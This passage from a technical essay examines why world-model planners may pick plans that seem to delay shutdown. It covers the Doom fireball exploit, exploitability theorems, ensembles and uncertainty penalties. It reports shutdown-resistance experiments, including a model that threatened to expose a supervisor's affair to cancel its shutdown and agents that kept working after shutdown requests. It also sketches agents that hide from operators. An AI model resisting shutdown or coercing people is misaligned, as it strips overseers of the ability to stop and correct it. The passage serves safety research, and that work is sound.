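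Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the engineers believe that true hazards differ between plans with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.002. They should keep only a fifth of each estimate's difference from the usual 1% hazard. The estimated hazard at the best-looking spot then rises from 0.35% to 0.87%, and the spot's value at 0.8 per step falls from 59 to 43, so the cleaner stays in the hall.

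Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this correction would come from. In the hall, the engineers could estimate them from the data. For places where the agent has never been, they would need another way to judge how wrong the model might be, and ensembles are meant to provide one.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known example of an agent that escapes a danger only in its model dates from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs at the player. The agent's reward was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. They trained it as follows:

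1. They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that moved at random.
2. A network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. The world model learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm looked for a controller, with only 1,088 parameters, that survived as long as possible inside the model.
5. They tested the controller in the real game.

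In early attempts, the controller moved in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could put it out by moving a certain way. These movements worked only in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the model's entire internal state, so the search could find actions that manipulated that state directly. Such a policy also tends to visit situations unlike those in the recorded runs, and the model is least accurate in those unfamiliar situations.

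The search took place inside the model before the agent acted, as in Dreamer, so the agent didn't plan while acting. Death by fireball also differs from shutdown as defined here, since no person decides on it. But the model represented it with the same kind of end-of-run flag, and the reward of 1 for each step survived is close to the one in the running example.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by adding randomness. Their model doesn't predict a single next frame. It predicts several possible ones with a probability for each, which suits a monster that may or may not fire. A setting called the temperature determines how random the draw is, and at a low temperature the model nearly always produces the likeliest outcome. They trained controllers at five temperatures, with these average survival times in steps:

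| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent | – | 820 ± 58 |

The first row has the largest gap, but it is a poor example of selection on errors. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Nearly every policy scored close to the maximum, so the search had almost nothing to choose between, and the controller it picked did no better in the real game than random play. The row for 1.00 is closer to this section's problem, because fireballs did appear in the model and the chosen controller still survived longer there than in the real game.

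Added randomness helped because it brought the fireballs back, so the controller had to learn to dodge, and because it made the trick movements unreliable. A trick that puts out a fireball depends on the model's internal state developing in a particular way, which a random draw can disrupt at any step, whereas dodging works in many different versions of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber report in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the paper, that too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. This is why the real score drops again at 1.30.

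The method is less promising against the hazard errors in the running example. If the model predicts a hazard of 0.35% throughout a room, a more random route through it doesn't change that prediction. Engineers would also have trouble choosing the temperature, because the scores in the model fall as the temperature rises, and only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best. The equivalent for shutdown would be to run each version of the agent until people had switched it off many times.

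### How often the chosen plans disappoint

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) described the general fault as overfitting, in which the planner fits its behaviour to the model's errors. This fault still affects recent systems. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) took 9,000 decisions from simulated robot-arm tasks. For each one, they restored the simulator to the same state and tried both the planner's proposal and a learned policy's action. The model predicted that the planner's proposal would do better in 91% of cases, but it did better in about 33%.

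Some of that gap may be due to ties, because Tran and Yu count a proposal as better only if it earned strictly more than the policy's action, and a task that rewards only success can easily give both the same result. Luck in the search can't explain much of the gap. The model's predictions are partly random, so a plan can win the search through a few lucky draws, but Tran and Yu scored each winning plan again with new draws before comparing it with the policy's action. Rescoring doesn't remove errors in the model itself, such as a hazard it has learned wrongly, because the model repeats them every time.

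A few steps can account for most of the error in a plan's predicted return. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) replaced parts of imagined Atari games with the real frames and measured how much this reduced the error. Replacing the steps around a reward or the end of a run removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for the same number of random steps. The imagined frames at these events looked about as accurate as the others. Replacing them also helped the models rank plans better.

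This is a reason to worry about shutdown, which takes a single step and can decide the value of a whole plan. A model might predict the image of the operator's hand on the switch perfectly and still get the end-of-run flag wrong. However, when Liu and Tang corrected only the predicted endings, they removed a median of 0.7% of the error, so nearly all of the error in these games came from rewards. Their imagined runs lasted 60 steps, which limits how much error a wrong ending can cause. The result might be different for an agent that counts reward hundreds of steps ahead.

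Other planners exploit their models less. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner tested overestimated its return, by about 2 points with 10-step plans and about 2.5 with 30-step plans. Adding a gradient-based optimiser to ordinary sampling didn't noticeably increase the overestimate. The paper attributes it to how the value estimate was trained. An overestimate that is nearly the same for every plan has little effect on which plan the planner picks.

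*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a simulated two-link arm swings itself upright. It suggests that the planner's short horizon and replanning at each step kept the errors small. Both would help less against a hazard error, because the value estimate Q can carry the error even if the planner looks only a few steps ahead, and new observations rarely reveal it. None of these four experiments included an operator who could switch the agent off, so they are evidence about selection on errors in general, not about how often it produces plans that only appear to delay shutdown.

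### Why some misranking is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) proves that, for large sets of policies, any model, however accurate, ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all the same.

Write J(π) for the value of a policy π in reality and J′(π) for its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

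J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

π is actually better, but π′ scores higher under the model. Shutdown fits this definition if "off" is a state that the agent can't leave and in which it earns nothing. A hazard error is then an error in the model's probability of moving to that state.

The theorem says that a model is always exploitable under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state.
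- The set of policies includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all small variations of it.
- Neither reality nor the model gives every policy the same value.
- Reality and the model don't rank all the policies in the same order.

The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value in reality and in the model. If some change raises the value in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, every improvement in reality is also an improvement in the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that all policies must then have the same order in the model as in reality, which the last condition rules out. Restricting the agent to policies within a small margin of the best doesn't help, because the theorem covers that set too.

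The third condition excludes the simplest version of the running example, in which all 1,000 plans are worth 50, because the planner can't pick a worse one however wrong the model is. The theorem applies once the plans also differ in reward, but it doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a finite list, such as 1,000 fixed plans. Some finite lists are safe with any model of how actions lead to new states. For example, if one policy earns the maximum reward in every state, another earns nothing in any state and a third is always in between, no error about where actions lead can change their order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that separates safe lists from unsafe ones.

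A misranked pair might also differ by a trivial amount. They therefore define a tolerance ε and call a model ε-exploitable only if both differences, the one in reality and the one in the model, are larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the model's largest error in predicting what follows from any action in any state. If the model is wrong only about shutdown, δ is its largest hazard error.

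In the running example, with δ = 0.0065 and a tolerance of 1 point, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, which gives a safe horizon of about 13 steps. The agent's effective horizon is 100 steps. The cleaner's trip to the best-looking spot far exceeds the tolerance, since the spot scores about 9 points higher than the hall in the model, but the hall is really better by 10. With a horizon of 13 steps, the planner would have stayed in the hall.

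To make a horizon of 100 steps safe at the same tolerance, the largest hazard error could be at most about 0.0001, or a hundredth of the hazard itself. If engineers estimated each plan's hazard separately, they would need roughly 10 million steps of data per plan, instead of 2,475. Most robots could not collect that much, though a model that shares data between plans would need less.

The formula gives the longest horizon that is safe in every case, and the example proving that no longer horizon is always safe closely resembles shutdown. In it, an agent earns 1 per step until it enters a state with no reward and no way out. One of its two actions is safe, and the other leads to that state with probability δ, but the model reverses the two. At a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.0065, the safe action is worth 100 and the other 61, while the model values the safe action at 61 and the other at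 100.

But the theorem guarantees only that a misranked plan exists, not that the planner will choose it. The plan also doesn't have to involve shutdown. A cleaning robot's model could predict shutdown perfectly and still be exploitable because it is wrong about how the wheels slip on a wet floor.

Because of the optimizer's curse, the planner tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates. Whether those plans seem to delay shutdown depends on which of the model's errors affect value most. In the running example, a lasting hazard error of 0.002 changes a plan's value about as much as a lasting 10% error in predicted reward. If the model predicts rewards to within 1%, the plans whose value it overestimates most will nearly all be plans whose hazard it underestimates.

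## When does a planner find a way that really works?

In the empty hall, the risk of shutdown was the same everywhere, so a plan could only seem to delay it. Few places are like that. In a furnished house, an owner can reach some spots more easily than others, so a robot vacuum cleaner really would run longer in the spots that are harder to reach. An accurate world model will predict this, even for spots where the cleaner has never been.

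### Routes the agent never tried

A world model predicts one step at a time, so a plan can be new even if every step in it is familiar. Suppose the cleaner's model has learned four facts, each from a different recording:

- The cleaner stops when somebody presses the switch on its lid.
- The owner can't reach the middle of the space under the bed.
- The cleaner fits under the bed.
- A full battery lasts two hours.

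No recording shows the cleaner avoiding its owner. But a model that has learned all four facts can predict that a fully charged cleaner under the bed will run for two hours.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested how well planners combine experience in this way. They trained a world model on recorded movements of a dot in two rooms joined by a door, and had a planner use it to bring the dot to a goal in the other room. The planner succeeded 80% of the time, and 34% of the time when they left out every recording in which the dot passed through the door. Without those recordings, four methods that learn a goal-reaching policy without a planner fell from around 90% to between 8% and 26%. HILP, a method that learns to move in any direction through an internal map, succeeded every time in both conditions, so planning isn't the only way to combine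 experience.

After training on random movements in only five mazes, the planner was the only method that reliably solved mazes with new layouts. Sobal and colleagues also reversed its objective, so that it moved away from a pursuer instead of towards a goal. Without further training, it evaded the pursuer better than HILP did. This test comes closest to shutdown avoidance, but the model didn't predict what the pursuer would do, and the planner only kept away from the pursuer's current position.

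A model can also learn to rate states as dangerous even if no run in its training data ended there. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart without a model of reward. After each failure, a network learned to rate the last few states as dangerous, with higher ratings closer to the end. The agent then took the action predicted to lead to the state with the lowest rating. It learned to balance the pole without encountering all the dangerous states. If engineers log shutdowns as terminations, a network like this will also learn to rate the moments before a shutdown as dangerous.

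Language models often fail to combine facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested them on questions that require connecting several facts in sequence, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, three large models got at least 94% of three-fact questions right. When they had to recall the facts, they got only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions right, although they knew each fact separately. An agent that reads about its shutdown procedure while it works may therefore connect the facts more easily than one that learned them in training.

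An agent may also know little about rare events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which somebody could extract from its choices. If an event has probability P, the extracted estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

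Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in a row, and f is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With f at 10%, the formula guarantees an estimate of a 1% hazard to within 0.2 percentage points only if the agent can achieve about 5,500 sub-goals in a row. So a very capable agent need not know much about a rare shutdown, though it might. The theorem also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown.

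### Four cases

A plan may delay shutdown in the model, in reality, in both, or in neither. Suppose the cleaner's only switch is on its lid, and the owner can walk into any room but can't reach under the bed or behind the sofa. As before, each trip takes ten steps without reward, and staying put is worth about 50.

| Trip | Does the model predict a delay? | Would there be one? | Predicted value | True value |
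|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the bed | Yes | Yes | 82 | 82 |
| To the bedroom | Yes | No | 82 | 41 |
| Behind the sofa | No | Yes | 41 | 82 |
| To the far end of the kitchen | No | No | 41 | 41 |

The planner has no reason to go behind the sofa, although this would delay shutdown just as much as going under the bed. The cleaner might still end up there by accident, perhaps because the floor is dusty. If the owner then can't switch it off, the recording will show the delay, and the model can learn from it.

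### What better data changes

With a perfect model, the predicted and true values would match for every trip. The cleaner would stop going to the bedroom, but it would still go under the bed, and it would now rate going behind the sofa just as highly. More accurate predictions remove the plans that only seem to work, keep the ones that do work, and can reveal more that work.

The change is gradual. Suppose that one of the 1,000 plans from the empty hall really halves the hazard, which makes it worth 67 instead of 50. The planner chooses it about 24% of the time, because the model's errors usually make some other plan look even safer. With four times as much data, it chooses the real plan about 95% of the time, and the average true value of its choice rises from 54 to 66. Engineers who judged the model by the reward it brings would see a clear improvement, even though the agent now delays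 its shutdown far more often.

More data doesn't always remove spurious plans. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that improves its actions by following the model's gradients. The planner found plans that reached the goal in the model but failed in the simulator. A planner that sampled many action sequences and refined the best ones, much as TD-MPC2 does, showed practically no gap between its results in the model and in the simulator.

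They tried two remedies. One was to run the gradient planner's own plans in the simulator and add the true outcomes to the model's training data. The planner's success rate rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but stayed at 76% on an object-pushing task and at 80% on a second navigation task. The other was to train the model on slightly altered inputs, with the alterations chosen to cause the largest prediction errors. This made the model's predictions respond more smoothly to changes in the actions, and success on the three tasks rose to 98%, 92% and 96%.

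So removing spurious plans may require training the model differently, not just on more data. None of these tasks included an operator who could end the run. But the better model made the planner more successful at its objective, and would do the same for a planner whose objective favours staying on.

A more accurate model could also discourage the planner from using a plan that really works, if it predicts how people will react. Suppose the owner eventually drags the cleaner out from under the bed and puts it away for good. Going there is then worth more than staying put only if the cleaner can stay for at least 95 steps. But the same model would make a delay look better if it predicted that the owner wouldn't notice. People can also stop such a plan from working by changing the world, for example by blocking the gap under the bed.

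### What failed plans cost

A spurious plan can do harm even though it doesn't delay shutdown. The cleaner loses 9 points of value by going to the bedroom, and an agent might also get in people's way. Suppose a warehouse robot's model confuses a fire alarm with the robot's off switch, and the robot parks in front of the alarm. Its operators can still switch it off, but they may not be able to raise the alarm in a fire.

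An agent may also go through many spurious plans before it gives up. In the earlier example, about 22 of the 1,000 unfamiliar spots would look safe enough to be worth leaving the hall for. If each failure corrected the model's prediction only for the spot where it happened, the cleaner would try about 22 spots before it settled in the hall. If one of those spots really was safer, the cleaner could discover this by trying it.

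Engineers often use failures to improve a model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a loop in which they run the planner in the real environment, add its failed runs to the training data, update the world model and retrain the planner. This makes sense for most tasks, but a recording of a failed attempt to avoid shutdown also shows who came to switch the agent off, how quickly and by what means. Training on that recording corrects the model's mistake and may also help the model predict what would have worked.

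The one advantage of failed plans is that people can see them. If the cleaning robot heads for the bedroom whenever its owner comes home, its engineers can find out why before they retrain it.

### Learning what an observer dislikes

An agent that can predict shutdown can also delay it by giving people less reason to shut it down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied agents whose runs an outside observer can end. Certain actions add to a hidden cost, and the chance that the observer ends the run at a given step is

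1 / (1 + e^(6 − C)),

where C is the total cost of the agent's recent actions. With no cost, the chance is 0.25% per step. It rises to 4.7% at a cost of 3 and to 50% at a cost of 6. After the run ends, the agent earns nothing.

The agent never sees the costs, so it estimates them from when its runs end and from all the steps at which the observer let it continue. The algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the cost of each action and uses the lowest of the three estimates. It then trains a policy, weighting later rewards by the predicted chance that the run will continue, as Dreamer does with its "continue" flag. Tennenholtz and colleagues also analysed a version that plans with its estimated model, and proved that its average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero over many runs.

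TermPG was tested in a driving game in which the car earns reward for overtaking. In one experiment, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. TermPG earned 8.7 points, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary algorithm and 5.9 for one with a fixed penalty for each termination. In another experiment, five people watched recorded drives and stopped the recording whenever the driving made them uncomfortable, often because the car was changing lanes for no apparent reason. A model trained on their 512 terminations then simulated the passenger. TermPG earned 8.3 points, or 11.8 with an extra penalty for predicted costs, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary algorithm and 7.4 for the one with the fixed penalty.

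Weighting later rewards by the predicted chance of continuing was important. Without it, TermPG's score fell to 6.9 with the coins and 5.9 with the human data. The experiments measured reward, not the number of terminations, so part of the gain may come from better driving between terminations.

An agent satisfies its overseers if it gives them less reason to shut it down, and resists them if it makes shutdown harder to carry out. TermPG could only satisfy the observer, because no action in the game affected the observer's ability to end the run. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem partly as designing agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests. Read literally, this definition would rule out a car that drives smoothly so that its passenger won't stop it, even though the passenger surely wants a smooth ride.

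But TermPG's learning rule would also favour undesirable ways of avoiding termination. If the passenger could see only part of the road, the algorithm would learn that collecting coins out of sight carries no risk of termination. The simulated passenger also forgot each coin after 30 of the car's decisions. A car that collected one coin every 30 decisions would face a termination risk of only 0.7% per decision, so it could learn how many coins the passenger tolerates instead of learning to avoid coins altogether.

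### Shutdown tests on language models

Language-model agents have avoided shutdown in several experiments. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model combined two facts from its context, which *ImplicitHop* suggests is easier than combining facts from memory.

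In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad, a message partway through warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, which meant it had really delayed the shutdown, at least within the test. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

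An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), responds to an earlier report of this experiment. It argues that the models resisted because they had conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which came first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

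| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with the rates for the thirteen models, because the test counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look at the files. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. The original experimenters' clarified prompts worked less well in the same test, so the wording mattered a good deal. Google DeepMind concludes that the test is too sensitive to instructions to be good evidence of a drive to survive, although it doesn't rule out a mild one.

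However, a planner needs no such drive, and it too would accept a shutdown that came after the task. One commenter on the post argued that the models had probably worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that clear instructions only outweighed this reasoning. Someone defending the study replied that avoiding shutdown for the sake of one particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that there was no evidence of the general tendency here. The first commenter's point is more relevant to planners, because all the shutdown-delaying plans in the running example serve a task.

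Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the thirteen-model experiment. It used a single task in which the models could do no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

*ShutdownMod* covers many more situations. It used 50 programming or command-line tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real developer sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. It inserted each of six shutdown requests at ten points in every task and session, and tested seven models, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a signature to see whether the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

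Non-compliance was usually more common in earlier runs without the signature check. In a further test on Terminal-Bench, the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results, where the right response was to carry on:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on unauthorised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
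| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is reasonable doubt about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests but complied with every request when it could check the signature, and it almost never obeyed an unauthorised one. But on SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt doesn't explain every case.

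The models gave mixed reasons for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no reason. *ShutdownMod* warns that stated reasons don't establish a model's motive.

If an agent gets its reward only when it finishes a task, staying on is worth more the closer it is to the end, so a planner should resist shutdown more as the task goes on. On SWE-bench, non-compliance did rise from 0.3% early in the runs to 1.2% late in them. But on Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

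### Were the language models planning?

None of these studies isolates planning with a learned world model as the cause. A language model that keeps working after a shutdown request may have predicted that stopping would leave the task unfinished. Or it may have misread the request or continued the pattern of the conversation.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that capable language-model agents contain some kind of world model. Cifuentes (2026) extended it in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. But an agent can contain a world model without using it to compare plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is now so broad that even a policy can count as containing one. Researchers could switch off MuZero's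 search to test whether it used its model to compare plans, but language models usually have no separate search to switch off.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether the models could have delayed shutdown in practice, because *ShutdownMod* blocked the commands they proposed after a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* also began each test with the request already sent, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

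## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties remove shutdown-delaying plans?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties can remove many plans that delay shutdown only in the model's predictions, but they aren't designed to remove plans that would really delay it. An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce, so a planner can average them or treat their disagreement as a warning. An uncertainty penalty is a number based on that disagreement, which the planner subtracts from the predicted reward. Both methods target errors in the model, so they aren't designed to remove a plan that relies on a correct prediction, such as that nobody can reach under the bed.

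### Planning with five models

One influential ensemble planner is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It works like this:

1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records what happens.
2. Five networks train on the recordings. Each gets its own random sample of the recorded steps, drawn with replacement, so some steps appear twice and others not at all.
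3. At each time step, the planner searches for the best sequence of actions, much as TD-MPC2 does. To score a candidate, it starts 20 simulated copies of the agent from the current state. Each copy follows one of the networks, which predicts a range of possible next states, and moves to a state drawn from that range.
4. The candidate's score is its total predicted reward, averaged over the copies.
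5. After each trial, the networks retrain on everything recorded so far.

Each network predicts a range of outcomes because the environment involves chance, such as whether an operator presses the button. The networks' predictions differ from each other because data is lacking, and only these differences should shrink as the agent collects more.

PETS learned to control a simulated running robot with an eighth as much data as a leading method without a world model. When Chua and colleagues compared PETS with simpler designs, a single network that predicted just one next state did worst. The full ensemble did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart.

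PETS doesn't penalise a plan when its networks disagree about it, and averaging over the networks can even favour such plans. Suppose four networks predict the usual 1% hazard in some room and the fifth predicts none. If each simulated copy follows the same network throughout, the room's average value over an unlimited horizon is about 60. If all five networks predicted 0.8%, which is the same average hazard, the room would be worth only 56.

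### When the models share an error

In the empty hall, hazard errors with a standard deviation of 0.002 made the best-looking of 1,000 plans seem to be worth 74 instead of 50. Suppose the planner now averages the estimates of five models, each with errors of that size. The result depends on how much of the error the models have in common:

| Error variance shared by the models | Lowest predicted hazard | Best plan's predicted value | The same plan at 0.8 reward per step |
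|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71% | 59 | 47 |
| Half | 0.50% | 67 | 54 |
| All | 0.35% | 74 | 59 |

The last column is for the unfamiliar spots where the cleaner would earn 0.8 per step instead of 1. If the models' errors are fully independent, the best of these spots scores less than the 50 for staying in the hall, so the cleaner stays. If the models share half of their error variance, the cleaner leaves. Adding models doesn't help much, because averaging can't reduce the shared half. Even with unlimited models, the best plan would seem to be worth about 65.

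The models would share most of their errors in the hall, because those errors come from the data. If the operator happened to press the button 20 times in 2,475 steps instead of the expected 25, every model trained on those steps would tend to underestimate the hazard. Resampling the data, as PETS does, gives each model an additional error of about the same size, and averaging reduces only this added error. If the models simply counted shutdowns, the best plan would seem to be worth about 78, slightly worse than with one model trained on all the data. Engineers would need five separate sets of recordings to make the errors fully independent, and one model trained on all five sets would do just as well.

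Resampling still helps because the five models now disagree by about as much as their shared error, which makes their disagreement a fair measure of how wrong they might be. It doesn't indicate the direction of the error, but a penalty can be calculated without it.

Some shared errors produce no disagreement between the models. The robot vacuum cleaner's recorded shutdowns all happened in the kitchen. Suppose it also spent many mornings in the bedroom. All five models then have plenty of bedroom data with no shutdowns in it, so they will all predict that the bedroom is safe. The owner's phone app works there too, but the recordings don't show this. Because the models agree, the trip to the bedroom gets no penalty and still scores 82, although its true value is 41.

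Wang and colleagues call this kind of problem common-mode failure and warn about it in systems where a world model shares data and representations with the policy or evaluator that relies on it. An ensemble trained on one household's routine has the same weakness, and another year of recordings of that routine wouldn't fix it.

### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proposed an uncertainty penalty in *MOPO*, a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. Wang and colleagues use MOPO as their representative defence against errors in predicted dynamics. MOPO trains a policy on imagined runs, as Dreamer does:

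1. Seven networks train on the recordings, and MOPO keeps the five that predict best on recorded steps held back for testing. Each predicts an average and a spread for the next state and reward.
2. An imagined run starts from a recorded state.
3. The policy chooses an action, and one of the five networks, picked at random, supplies the next state and reward.
4. MOPO subtracts λ · u from that reward. Here u is the largest spread that any of the five networks predicts, and λ is a coefficient chosen by the engineers.
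5. After between one and five steps on the standard tasks, the imagined run stops. The policy trains on a mixture of about 5% recorded steps and 95% imagined ones.

The penalty helped most on tasks that required new behaviour. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot recorded running straight ahead had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. In another test, a robot recorded while running had to learn to jump, and the scores were 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it. The second comparison is less reliable, because the scores without the penalty varied enormously between repeats, and a closely related method with no penalty scored 2,971.

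On the jumping task, MOPO also beat the best recorded run, which scored 1,809. Yu and colleagues wanted a method that could depart from the recorded behaviour when the model was reliable enough. Such a method would also allow an agent that might be shut down to find ways of staying on that were not in the recorded runs.

### Why the penalty can give a lower bound

In theory, a large enough penalty guarantees that a plan is never worth less than its penalised score. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and J′(π) for its value according to the model, as before. Yu and colleagues compare the two by switching from the model to reality one step later each time:

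1. Let W(j) be the expected return if the first j steps follow the model and all later steps follow reality. Then W(0) is the true value J(π), and W(j) approaches J′(π) as j grows.
2. W(j) and W(j + 1) differ only in where one next state comes from. In W(j + 1) the model supplies it, in W(j) reality does, and both continue in reality from there.
3. The difference between them is therefore γ^(j+1) times the gap between the average true value of the predicted next state and that of the actual next state.
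4. If no reward is negative and none exceeds r_max, every true value lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). The gap is then at most D · r_max/(1 − γ), where D is the total variation error, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event.
5. One step's model error therefore costs at most γ · r_max/(1 − γ) · D, measured in reward at that step.

If λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) and u is never smaller than D, subtracting λ · u from each predicted reward removes at least as much value as model errors could add, so the penalised value is a lower bound on J(π).

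In the running example, λ is 99. The best-looking plan in the hall has a predicted hazard of 0.35% and a true hazard of 1%, so D is 0.0065. The penalty takes 0.64 off each step's reward, which lowers the plan's score from 74 to about 26, below its true value of 50. The bound is loose because it assumes that a wrongly predicted shutdown could lose the full 100 points, when staying on is worth only 50. Subtracting the actual loss from the error, 0.32 per step, would give a score of 50.

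Such a penalty would stop the planner from choosing harmful spurious plans. If the model predicts the hall correctly, staying there scores 50 with no penalty. Another plan can beat staying only if its penalised score is above 50, which means its true value is above 50 too.

Ni and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers policies that remember the past and errors in predicted reward. They allow negative rewards, which doubles the constant. For the plan in the hall, their bound on the difference between predicted and true value is about 97 points, while the actual difference is about 24.

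### How reliable is the uncertainty estimate?

The guarantee holds only if u is at least as large as the real error at every step. Yu and colleagues admit they cannot ensure this for the spread their networks predict, and Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted spread can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 comparison of uncertainty penalties, found that the variance across the ensemble followed the true error most closely in an imagined run of a simulated hopping robot. That is encouraging for ensembles, but the comparison measured errors in predicting how the robot moves and did not test predictions of whether somebody switches it off.

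Predicted spread is an especially poor guide to errors about shutdown, because it shrinks as the predicted chance of shutdown approaches zero. A 1% chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.10, and a 0.35% chance gives about 0.06. If engineers extended MOPO's penalty to a learned end-of-run flag, a place that the model wrongly rated as safe would get a smaller penalty than an equally risky place it rated correctly. Disagreement between models doesn't have this particular fault.

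But disagreement can also be too small, because the planner searches for large errors. The typical hazard error in the hall is 0.002, while the error in the best-looking plan is more than three times that. If u were 0.002 for every plan, the best-looking plan would still score nearly 60 after the full theoretical penalty, although it is worth 50. Every unfamiliar plan would get the same penalty, so the penalty wouldn't change their order and would only affect whether the cleaner leaves the hall at all.

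The coefficient λ matters just as much. Yu and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 5 on the standard benchmark tasks. These aren't directly comparable with the theoretical 99, because they multiply a predicted spread instead of a total variation error, and rewards in those tasks are on a different scale. Yu and colleagues point out that the best coefficient depends on whether u overestimates or underestimates the true error.

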